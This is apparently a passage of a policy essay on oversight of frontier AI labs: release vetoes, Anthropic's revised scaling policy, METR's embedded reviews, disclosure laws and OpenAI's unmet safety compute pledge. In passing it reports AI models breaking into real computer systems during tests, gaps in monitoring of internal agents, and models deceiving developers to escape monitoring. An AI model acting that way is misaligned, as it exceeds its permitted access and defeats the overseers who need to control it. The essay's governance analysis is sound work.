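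Sam McCandlish held the post for its first year, and Jared Kaplan took over in October 2024. Both are co-founders and have a say in how the founders vote their controlling share. A co-founder is harder to ignore than an ordinary compliance officer and would probably be harder to dismiss, but he is also part of the leadership whose decisions he is supposed to check.

The main document in the process is the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. It covers all the company's publicly released models and some that it uses only internally. Each of the people involved has a different part:

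1. Anthropic's specialists assess the risks and write a draft.
2. Other employees look for gaps and weak reasoning. Trusted outsiders usually comment too.
3. The chief executive and the officer decide whether the assessment is good enough and what it means for developing and deploying models.
4. They send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

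Management ordinarily makes the decision before it goes to the directors and trustees. They can object, and the board can overrule management under its general authority, but the policy doesn't require their consent. Kevin Frazier, who studies AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he didn't think he had seen anything in Anthropic's prospectus that explicitly required management to defer to the board on such decisions.

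The policy does require both the board and the Trust to approve the Risk Report in one situation, which is when the argument that rival models already pose much the same danger, so that Anthropic's own adds little, plays a major role in Anthropic's decision to go ahead with a dangerous model. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI, describes this as an additional oversight commitment for special cases.

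This approval right is the closest the trustees come to a release veto, because they can withhold approval without first replacing any directors. But it is narrow. Risk Reports don't accompany every new model, so a model could already be in use when the trustees vote. The chief executive and the officer presumably also make the first judgment about whether the argument played a "major role". And the board can remove the right without the trustees' agreement, because it comes from a policy that the board can change after consulting the Trust.

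Anthropic and OpenAI differ in who approves changes to their safety policies. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer can propose a revision, but the board must approve it. Under OpenAI's framework, the chief executive or his delegate decides on revisions.

### What happened to Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's directors have approved several revisions to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in 2026, and the first changed the policy's central promise. Earlier versions committed the company not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, so it would have to stop if a model became dangerous faster than Anthropic could make it safe. The 2025 version softened this slightly. If the stronger safeguards a model needed weren't ready, Anthropic would act promptly to reduce the risk to an acceptable level in the meantime.

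Version 3.0, from February 2026, replaced the general promise with commitments that depend on what other companies are doing. They apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could do the work of all of Anthropic's researchers or dramatically accelerate AI progress.

Anthropic promises to delay such a model in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will wait until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

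Suppose instead that Anthropic and two rivals are about to develop highly capable models at the same time, and one of the rivals has poor safeguards. The first commitment wouldn't require Anthropic to delay, because it isn't clearly ahead, and neither would the second, because one of its competitors can't show that its model is safe. Anthropic could go ahead, but it would have to explain the risk in public and, if it relied heavily on the comparison with its rivals, get the approval of the board and the Trust.

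Anthropic justifies the change by arguing that one company's pause might make the world less safe. If careful developers stopped while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the chance to do safety research on the most advanced models. The argument is serious, and the company is right that the danger depends on the whole industry. But the commercial pressure to continue would be strongest in a close race against less careful rivals, which is where the promise to pause no longer applies. Anthropic also judges for itself whether the evidence about its competitors is clear enough.

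The old promise was always weaker than it may have sounded, because the board could amend the policy, and eventually did. In the new version, Anthropic is at least more candid about when it expects to keep going. Version 3.2, from April, also entitled the trustees to regular briefings and let them call for an external review of a Risk Report.

Readers of version 3.0 wondered whether Anthropic had given up pausing in other situations. Anthropic (2026) replied in version 3.1 that it remained free to pause whenever it thought appropriate. The policy now adds that the company would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer, which states an intent but doesn't commit it to pause. Any company is free to stop work on its own product, whereas the earlier promise was meant to leave Anthropic no choice.

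### Google DeepMind's councils

Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, relies on internal councils. The laboratory's *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (2025) describes two of them. The AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, studies the risks of highly capable AI and recommends safety measures. The Responsibility and Safety Council checks research and projects against Google's AI principles. Its chairs at the time were Lila Ibrahim, the laboratory's chief operating officer, and Helen King, who leads the laboratory's work on responsibility.

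The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* gives a council a much stronger role than the advisory one those descriptions suggest. If a model reaches one of the framework's danger thresholds, Google can make it generally available only after an "appropriate corporate governance body" has found the argument for its safety adequate. The framework's examples of such bodies are the two DeepMind councils and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. A September 2025 revision extended these reviews to some large-scale internal uses of models.

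On paper, this goes further than OpenAI's process, since a Google council has to be satisfied before the launch, while OpenAI only has to hear from its group, and sometimes doesn't have to do that. However, Google hasn't explained in the framework which council decides in a given case, how its members vote or whether a senior executive can overrule them. The word "appropriate" also lets Google choose a more sympathetic council. Without those details, it's difficult to tell whether the councils can actually say no to Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, or to his superiors at Google.

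### When the reviewers and the chief executive disagree

The published rules suggest the following answers for a reviewer who thinks that a model is too dangerous to release:

| Reviewer | Can they block the release? | Whom can they appeal to? | Who can remove them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | No | No formal appeal, but the SSC can review the decision | Presumably the chief executive or his delegate, who appoints them for one-year terms |
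| OpenAI and Microsoft's Deployment Safety Board | Supposedly, but Microsoft tested GPT-4 without its approval | No published procedure | Presumably the two companies |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | Apparently, by refusing to approve | No formal appeal, but the board and the Trust see the report | Presumably the chief executive or the board |
| Google DeepMind's councils | Apparently, once a model reaches a danger threshold | No published procedure | Presumably Google's management |

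"Presumably" appears in every row because the companies have written much more about measuring a model's abilities than about what happens to a person who refuses to approve its release. Anthropic's policy, for instance, has no rule for a disagreement between the officer and the chief executive. If the officer continues to refuse, the chief executive would have to give way, take the matter to the board or replace the officer.

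There are good reasons to leave most release decisions to people inside the company. They know how their colleagues trained the model, and can ask for another experiment the same afternoon. OpenAI made a public announcement about Astra within days of getting worrying test results, and a committee of part-time directors would struggle to move that fast without its own staff. Internal reviewers can also step in during training, when the model's design is easier to change and a dangerous experiment can still be stopped, while a board that sees the finished model a week before launch has fewer options.

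Employees may also be more willing to bring bad news to a colleague than to a director they have never met. If every internal review could end in a public veto, product teams might be more guarded in what they write down.

The reviewers on OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group depend on the person most likely to want the release. Altman or his delegate chooses the group's members, picks its chair and decides each year whether to reappoint them. The chair makes any final decision for the group, so replacing one person could be enough to change its advice. A chief executive could influence members without threatening them, because those who enjoy the job would know that their terms were about to end.

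Regular reporting to the board reduces this problem, and Anthropic does more of it than OpenAI's framework requires. Its directors receive each Risk Report with the internal criticism of it, so they can see whether the specialists had doubts that the chief executive and the officer set aside. Staff can also report a breach of the policy anonymously, and if the complaint is about the officer, at least one director must receive it.

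Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's framework protects the reviewer's job. Chief risk officers at banks face a similar conflict, because they sometimes have to oppose profitable business that the chief executive wants. International guidelines from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision (2015) call for board approval before a bank removes its chief risk officer. Anthropic could adopt the same rule for its Responsible Scaling Officer, and OpenAI for the chair of its Safety Advisory Group, without delaying releases.

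## Outside reviewers at Anthropic and OpenAI: access by law and by invitation

Outside reviewers don't depend on a chief executive for a salary or another term on a committee, but they do need access to the company. So far, most have got it by invitation. Laws in California, New York and the European Union also require companies to disclose some information, though usually in much less detail than an invited reviewer can see.

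METR, the nonprofit that compared the companies' safety frameworks, has probably had the deepest access of any outside group. Its work at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 shows how much an invited reviewer can learn and what the company still controls.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

From August 12 to October 29, METR staff worked at Anthropic to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The project took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and included about fifteen interviews with Anthropic's staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's staff also saw internal figures on headcount, computing power, and the test scores of unreleased models, as well as forecasts for a future model, almost none of which a shareholder could get by demanding records.

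METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up and was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain it.

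The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before. But other methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. Someone who saw only these figures could reasonably think the acceleration was modest.

METR relied more heavily on evidence that the public can't see. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. This included estimates of algorithmic progress (improvements in the methods used to train models) and details of bottlenecks that might slow the research down. Anthropic said this information could help other developers move faster. That is a good reason for at least some of the redactions, since a safety group shouldn't want to publish instructions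 for doubling the speed of AI research.

It does mean readers have to trust METR's judgment on evidence that, as METR acknowledged, often had several plausible interpretations. One reason to trust it is that its staff don't seem to have been looking for this answer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that they hadn't expected a substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, one of METR's researchers, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

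Anthropic also cancelled part of the project midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion on it. In that part, METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR could tell the public about the cancellation, but it couldn't insist on seeing the figures.

### Two versions of the August Risk Report

METR also reviewed two sections of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August.

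The first section dealt with misalignment, the danger that a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the company's internal version of the report. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, but mainly because its models weren't yet capable enough to cause one, and less because of its safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and examples missing from the public version made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but did neither.

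The second section concerned AI that does AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The public and private versions of the Risk Report differed on this point. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up in the public version but put it below a factor of two, while its central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators. The public statement was defensible, but people who read only the public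 version could not have known how close the estimate was to two.

A doubling mattered because Anthropic makes special commitments in its safety framework for models that dramatically accelerate AI progress. Ajeya Cotra of METR read the November assessment and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed that threshold.

No known term of the arrangement required Anthropic to reply. But on November 10, five days after METR published, the company stated in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on its observations of current models. METR's findings probably influenced the timing. The share offering that month gave Anthropic another reason to update its position, because investors can sue over a misleading prospectus.

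### Who sets the terms

Anthropic chose METR for this work and decided what to show it. METR is more financially independent than a financial auditor, which is paid by the company it audits. It is funded mainly by donations and takes no funding from AI companies or gifts from employees of frontier developers, though it uses a large amount of free access to the companies' models. It also earns a small part of its income from advising the European AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules on advanced models.

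METR still depends on companies to grant it access again, and it acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect this. Hiring creates another conflict of interest. One member of METR's team at Anthropic had discussed a job with the company, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work.

The terms have varied by project. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in early 2026 in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models. A company that disliked what METR was finding could have dropped out without the public knowing. For the October review of misalignment risk, Anthropic could have blocked publication.

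METR had more protection in the November assessment because it could say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted evidence. If METR had lacked that right, readers might have mistaken the benchmark figures for its whole case.

Anthropic has promised more access of this kind. On October 15, 2026, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access", and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face. It wants its evaluators to be independent, which includes holding no equity in the company. It had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

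The following month, OpenAI announced its own program of assessments from inside the company. It had already benefited from outside access when METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, tested its monitoring of internal AI agents and found gaps. OpenAI then widened the monitoring.

All these arrangements depend on the companies' consent. Nothing Anthropic has published gives METR a right to stay if the company withdraws that consent. An embedded evaluator can question engineers and compare public claims with private data, which is most of what an auditor does, but has no audit right if the company can end the arrangement.

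Companies have legitimate reasons to keep some control over outside reviews. Every outsider with access to secrets is another target for thieves. METR reported in August that attackers had stolen a key it used for public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had obtained nothing sensitive. An evaluator might also misunderstand a result that the company's engineers could quickly explain. That is a good reason to let the company comment on a draft, but not to let it veto the final version.

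In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that outside reviewers should publish as much of their evidence as they can, not only their verdicts. She writes that companies' safety claims are often too vague to verify, and that outside scientists can't help set standards without knowing what is happening inside the companies. Published evidence also lets people judge the reviewers. If reviewers publish only a conclusion, a company can invite the friendliest ones and few people will notice.

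Six weeks later, METR published its assessment of Anthropic without most of the best evidence. The assessment fell well short of Cotra's standard because of Anthropic's choice, not METR's. As a compromise, a public body that can keep secrets could receive the full version. Mowshowitz supports journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would legally require disclosure instead of relying on the company's consent.

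### Disclosure required by law

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, usually called SB 53, has applied since January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment and disclose how far outsiders took part in it. They must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries, which the public doesn't see, of the risks from models they use internally.

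New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and later amended to follow California's law closely, is due to take effect in January 2027. In the EU, companies can sign a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI and use it to show that they meet their legal obligations under the AI Act. Those that don't sign must show this some other way.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
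|---|---|---|---|
| What the public gets | Safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | Much the same | Summaries, where these help to reduce the risk |
| What officials get | Summaries of risks from internal use, and incident reports | Incident reports, which go to a new state office | The framework, a detailed report on each model, and incident reports |
| Outside assessment | Not required | Not required | Required for the riskiest models, with exceptions |
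| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act |

The EU's rules go furthest. The code requires an outside assessment unless the company's model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or the company has searched for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. The company also picks the evaluator, so the reviewer is not fully independent. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and fine companies that refuse. If it finds a serious risk, it can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission therefore has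 a right to information and something close to a veto over releases, though only for the European market.

The American laws are much weaker. A million-dollar fine means little to a company with billions in revenue. Neither law requires an outside audit. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required one every year, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

SB 53 also lets companies redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. METR had roughly the same protection at Anthropic, except that it had read the full version first.

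The duty to report incidents under SB 53 is narrow. Losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring can also count, but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face without physically hurting anyone, so OpenAI's lawyers could reasonably argue that the company didn't have to report one of the most serious AI incidents of the year. The reporting deadline also runs only from when a company discovers an incident, and OpenAI took a week to discover this one.

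### Employees who report a danger

Employees often learn of a problem long before outsiders do. SB 53 protects staff who manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or a violation of the law, to California's attorney general, to federal authorities or to someone inside the company with the power to investigate. The larger developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and report to their officers and directors every quarter.

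SB 53's protection doesn't extend to conversations with a journalist or with METR. This might matter to people like the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026, who said that their work with outside experts was part of their jobs. The law would probably have protected them if they had reported a catastrophic danger to the attorney general, but it would do much less for a researcher dismissed for discussing the same danger with an outside evaluator. Other employees can use California's general whistleblower law, but it mainly covers reports of lawbreaking, and training a dangerous model is often legal.

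Anthropic's share offering gave its employees another protection, because federal law forbids listed companies from retaliating against staff who report suspected securities fraud. An engineer who believes the company has misled investors about a safety risk can report it to the Securities and Exchange Commission. This is an indirect way to protect the public from AI, because the engineer would need to connect the danger to what investors were told, but it could work.

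Legal protection also depends on whether employees feel free to speak. In May 2024 Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI's exit agreements threatened to take back departing employees' vested equity if they criticized the company. Altman apologized within days, and OpenAI then released former employees from the restriction, although no law or director had forced it to.

### The Federal Trade Commission's demands

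The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, can also demand information without an invitation. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency had opened an investigation that summer and reportedly wanted documents about incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. By the end of October it was also demanding testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). People at other AI companies had received similar demands.

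Anthropic could drop METR's check of its computing power halfway through, but not an FTC investigation. The company can negotiate over a subpoena or challenge it, but if the challenge fails, a court can order the company to comply. Executives who testify under oath also risk prosecution if they lie.

The FTC is using its general power over unfair or deceptive business practices, so its questions are narrower than METR's. It can ask whether a company told customers the truth about a safeguard, but it has no obvious authority to decide that a training run is too dangerous. It also lacks METR's specialist experience. Investigations of this kind usually stay confidential for a long time, so the public may learn little until there is a settlement or lawsuit.

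A settlement could matter more than the documents. When the FTC settles privacy and data security cases, it often requires regular outside assessments of the company for up to 20 years. A similar order against an AI company would create a lasting audit right that the company couldn't cancel. Anthropic has warned that the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models.

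### Whether information matters without a veto

A skeptic could still argue that published reviews make little difference if a company can ignore them and lose only some good publicity. This view has some support. METR's reviews often appear weeks or months after the company has begun using the models in question, and no reviewer's report is publicly known to have made Anthropic or OpenAI cancel a profitable release.

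Outside review can have an effect even when the reviewer has no formal power. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February Risk Report didn't adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion only because other evidence supported it. METR then prepared a second review to cover the changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report. Nobody could force Anthropic to revise its reasoning, but leaving a known error in a public document would have been embarrassing.

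Preparing for outside review led Anthropic to find an incident it had missed, before METR had read any transcripts. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. While gathering transcripts to share with METR in August, staff discovered that the search had missed some. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that they then found a fourth incident, from January, and widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. The wider search turned up no other case as serious. Anthropic might eventually have found the fourth incident without METR's review.

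Other evidence is harder to interpret. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes changes the company made to its security and training after disclosing the first three incidents, and Cotra notes that both Anthropic and OpenAI reported slowing some training to improve safety. Publication may have added pressure, but a company that discovers its models breaking into other people's computers has plenty of reason to act even without publicity.

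In most of these cases, the company could fix the problem without giving up much, for example by correcting a report or searching more transcripts. It would give up far more by holding back a model while rivals release theirs. Publicity alone probably works well for getting a company to make small fixes but poorly for getting it to delay a release, which requires someone with the power to stop the company.

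Whoever holds that power also needs the information. Anthropic's directors and trustees already receive each Risk Report, but the company hasn't said publicly whether they have seen METR's full findings on how fast Anthropic's research is accelerating. Giving METR a standing right to send them the unredacted findings would reveal nothing to competitors.

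## OpenAI's promise of a fifth of its computing power for safety research

Safety researchers need computing power as well as information, because they have to train and run models to test their ideas. At frontier developers, management decides how much they get. In July 2023 OpenAI promised to dedicate a fifth of its computing power to research on controlling future AI, but less than a year later it closed the team leading that research. People who knew the team's work said it had never received anything close to the promised amount.

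A shortage of computing power can slow down even an excellent team. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which progress in AI software is proportional to labor⁰·⁵⁵ × computing power⁰·⁴⁵. If safety research works the same way, a team with a quarter of the computing power it had planned for would make about 54% of the progress it had planned. To make up the difference, it would need roughly three times as many researchers. These are rough estimates because the equation wasn't designed for safety research.

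### The wording of the promise

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. The team had four years to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. OpenAI expected existing methods, which relied on people to supervise a model, to fail once models became too capable for people to judge.

The team planned to build an AI system about as good at this research as a human, then use "vast amounts of compute" to run the research at a much larger scale. The team also planned to train misaligned models on purpose to check that its methods could catch them. The plan required a large computing budget.

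OpenAI said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. Leike wrote at the time that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). The South China Morning Post left out the words "to date" and described the pledge as 20% of the computing power OpenAI "has secured over the next four years". That wording sounds like a much bigger promise, a share of everything the company would acquire by 2027.

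As an invented example, suppose a company has secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023, and its total grows tenfold to 1,000 units by July 2027:

| Promise | Units for safety research | Share of the 2027 total |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of what the company had secured by July 2023 | 20 | 2% |
| 20% of everything it secures by July 2027 | 200 | 20% |

Tenfold growth in four years is a cautious assumption. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's spending on computing power is roughly tripling each year. At that rate, a tenfold rise takes just over two years.

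The promise may still have been generous when OpenAI made it. "Secured" presumably included computing power that the company had ordered but not yet received, and few safety teams could have expected so much.

### What the team received

OpenAI's leaders divided up computing power in a budget that they reassessed every quarter. Between reassessments, researchers who needed more could request "flex" compute. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the Superalignment team, who said that the team got far less than 20% in the regular budget and that leaders routinely rejected its flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and Mira Murati was among those involved in the decisions.

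The team published some research, including experiments from December 2023 in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one. But one source told Kahn that the team lacked the computing power for its more ambitious ideas.

Five sources said the problem got worse after Sutskever voted to fire Sam Altman in November 2023. Sutskever lost his board seat and never returned to work, so the team no longer had anyone with enough influence to argue for its share. Another source said the refusals had started well before the firing. If so, even a co-founder with a board seat couldn't get the team the computing power he had announced.

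Leike resigned in May 2024. He wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and was sometimes "struggling for compute". Palazzolo reports in *What Altman Will Do to Make OpenAI Live Up to Its Name* that he also felt the team had too little say over the company's work. On the day Leike gave his reasons, Goldman (2024) relayed a Bloomberg report that OpenAI had dissolved the team. Quartz reported that OpenAI confirmed this and said other research groups would take over the team's work. The company reassigned the roughly 25 people left on the team.

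Altman and Greg Brockman thanked Leike and wrote that OpenAI's safety work had to keep improving as each new model raised the stakes. They wanted to focus on testing models already in development and do less theoretical work on future ones. That strategy is defensible, but it doesn't explain what happened to the 20%. OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's request for comment. Fortune (2024) named eight more researchers who had left by late August, including co-founder John Schulman.

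Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who had supervised Sutskever's doctorate, blamed the dispute on money. According to Fortune (2024), he said people interested in safety had wanted significant resources for it, while "people interested in profits like Sam Altman didn’t". But Hinton didn't work at OpenAI, and a company short of chips might have turned the team down even if its leaders cared about safety.

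### What the later testimony adds

Witnesses in *Musk v. Altman* discussed the team in May 2026, but none of their reported testimony shows how much computing power it received. Sutskever said that the team had been doing OpenAI's most important work "for the long term", according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*, a repost of a WIRED article.

Rosie Campbell, who had worked on a separate team called AGI Readiness, testified that OpenAI closed both her team and Superalignment. According to Piedmont Exedra, she said she learned of this at the end of 2024. That is probably right for her own team, but OpenAI had confirmed the end of Superalignment in May of that year. She doubted that OpenAI could achieve its mission without the kind of work these teams did. Under cross-examination, she said that computing power was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission",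 which is hard to reconcile with Superalignment's plan.

The evidence of a shortfall therefore still comes mainly from Leike's posts and Kahn's anonymous sources. The sources had good reason to stay anonymous, because OpenAI's exit agreements threatened their equity, and their accounts fit what Leike said under his own name. It seems very likely that the team got much less computing power than it had been led to expect.

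It is less clear whether OpenAI broke its promise. It had pledged the computing power to the problem, not to this team alone, and said it expected "many teams to contribute". The four years also don't end until July 2027. OpenAI could still claim to have kept its promise by adding up the computing power used for relevant work across the company, although it doesn't appear to have published such a total.

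### Why nobody could enforce it

Despite OpenAI's public promise, the team had no computing budget that was protected from cuts by management. Its leaders, Sutskever and Leike, had to request a share every quarter from executives who also had products to launch.

Even a sympathetic executive would have had trouble working out how much computing power OpenAI owed the team. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had told the team whether the promise meant 20% in each of the four years or 5% a year. Because management could also have provided 1% or 2% a year at first and left most of the total until the fourth year, the team could never show that OpenAI was behind schedule.

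OpenAI's board could have ordered management to provide the computing power. One director couldn't do this alone, and no known account describes the board considering it. Sutskever might have raised the issue while he was a director, but he left the board four months after the announcement.

Outsiders were even less able to enforce the promise. OpenAI had made it in a blog post, and nobody outside the company had signed a contract for the computing power. A researcher who took a job because of the announcement might have tried to sue for misrepresentation, but would have struggled to prove how much computing power OpenAI owed or when it was due.

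### Safety budgets in 2026

Anthropic has published the clearest recent figure, an estimate that safety work used about 6% of its research and development computing power in the single week of July 13 to 20, 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026). The estimate leaves out the computing power that serves customers, so safety work's share of the company's total would be lower.

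A small share can still be a lot of money. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You. If half of that went to research and development, which is only an illustrative guess, 6% of that half would be about $300 million in three months. The company's entire bill for 2023 was $433 million.

Anthropic hasn't promised to keep the share at 6%. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that the company had always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying and addressing AI's risks and informing the public about them. That could be true of staff time even if safety gets a small share of computing power, but nobody can check the claim without a figure.

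Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* recommends that outside evaluators monitor, among other things, how labs divide their computing power. That same autumn, Anthropic cancelled METR's check of how the company divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. The 6% figure is therefore still Anthropic's own estimate.

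OpenAI and Google DeepMind don't appear to have published a comparable share. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of running the models being monitored, but that covers detecting dangerous agents rather than researching why they became dangerous. According to The Mendocino Voice, Altman testified that the OpenAI Foundation funds research on AI "resilience", but this funding doesn't entitle OpenAI's own safety researchers to any of the company's computing power.

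Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* says it isn't clear how much of Google DeepMind's computing power supports Google's ordinary business instead of frontier AI, so even the total for frontier AI is uncertain.

| | Commitment | Reported use | Company's own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 20% of the computing power secured by July 2023, over four years | Far less than 20% for the Superalignment team, according to Kahn's sources | No known overall share |
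| Anthropic | No known minimum | No independently checked figure | About 6% of research and development computing power in one week of July 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | No known minimum | No known figure | No known figure |

### The case for leaving it to management

A research team can't always predict its computing needs months ahead. Some safety projects need thousands of chips, while others need a few people and a small model. If a company reserves a fifth of its computing power for a team that can use only a tenth, chips sit idle or researchers run wasteful experiments to protect next year's allocation. If management is free to reallocate computing power, it can move the spare capacity the same day.

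*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) offers some evidence that this flexibility is worth less than it seems. In Gan's economic model, a company divides its computing power among safety research, research on making models more capable, and serving customers. Committing to one of the fixed shares he tested before anyone knew how well safety research would work had little downside, unless the safety research also made models more capable.

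That exception matters because a lot of research does both. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product. Superalignment's main goal was to build an AI system that could do alignment research, and such a system could probably do other AI research too. If management can count any useful improvement as safety work, it can meet almost any target by relabeling work it had already planned.

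Dean and Larsen (2026) acknowledge in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that the line between safety and capabilities research is hard to draw. They count any work that makes models more capable as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety. This makes it harder to inflate the safety figure, but it could also discourage companies from doing valuable safety research that helps their products.

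These are good reasons to let management choose projects and reassign spare computing power, but weaker reasons to let it cut the safety team's total whenever a product needs more chips, because that is when the team most needs protection.

### How a binding budget could work

A company could adopt a rule like this invented one:

> Each quarter, at least 10% of the computing power used for research and development goes to safety research. The head of safety chooses the projects. Other teams may borrow unused computing time but must return it the next quarter. Only the board may approve a shortfall, and an outside auditor reports the actual figures to the board.

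This would avoid the main problems with the 2023 promise. The amount would grow with the company's research, everyone would know when it was due, and a vice president couldn't refuse it. The borrowing clause would keep chips from sitting idle. The figure of 10% is arbitrary, and a company would also have to define safety research.

Dean and Larsen propose that a company log every job with its chip time, owner, and details such as the code and data it used. AI tools and people would then sort the jobs into categories, and an outside auditor would check the results. The company might publish the totals every two weeks, along with descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that it had classed as not advancing capabilities. Readers could then see whether it was passing off product work as safety research.

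The system's designers think extra safeguards could limit the error to about 6%, even if a company tried hard to cheat. They designed it to verify a slowdown in capabilities research, where an error of that size may be tolerable. It could be a serious problem for verifying a safety budget, since Anthropic's whole estimated share is about 6% of a smaller total.

The rule would also be harder to drop if it were in a contract instead of a company policy. The OpenAI Foundation may already be able to demand computing power for safety research, because the company must supply the resources the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission.

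A law could apply the same minimum to every developer, so that a careful company wouldn't lose ground by keeping to it. Gan cites such a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which would set minimum shares of computing power for customers and for safety research whose results are open to scrutiny. Using his own model, he suggests taking the extra computing power from customers early on. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, this cuts it to 51%, and if the chance is 25%, this cuts it to 14%. He assumed the starting figures, so the results can help compare policies but can't predict the future.

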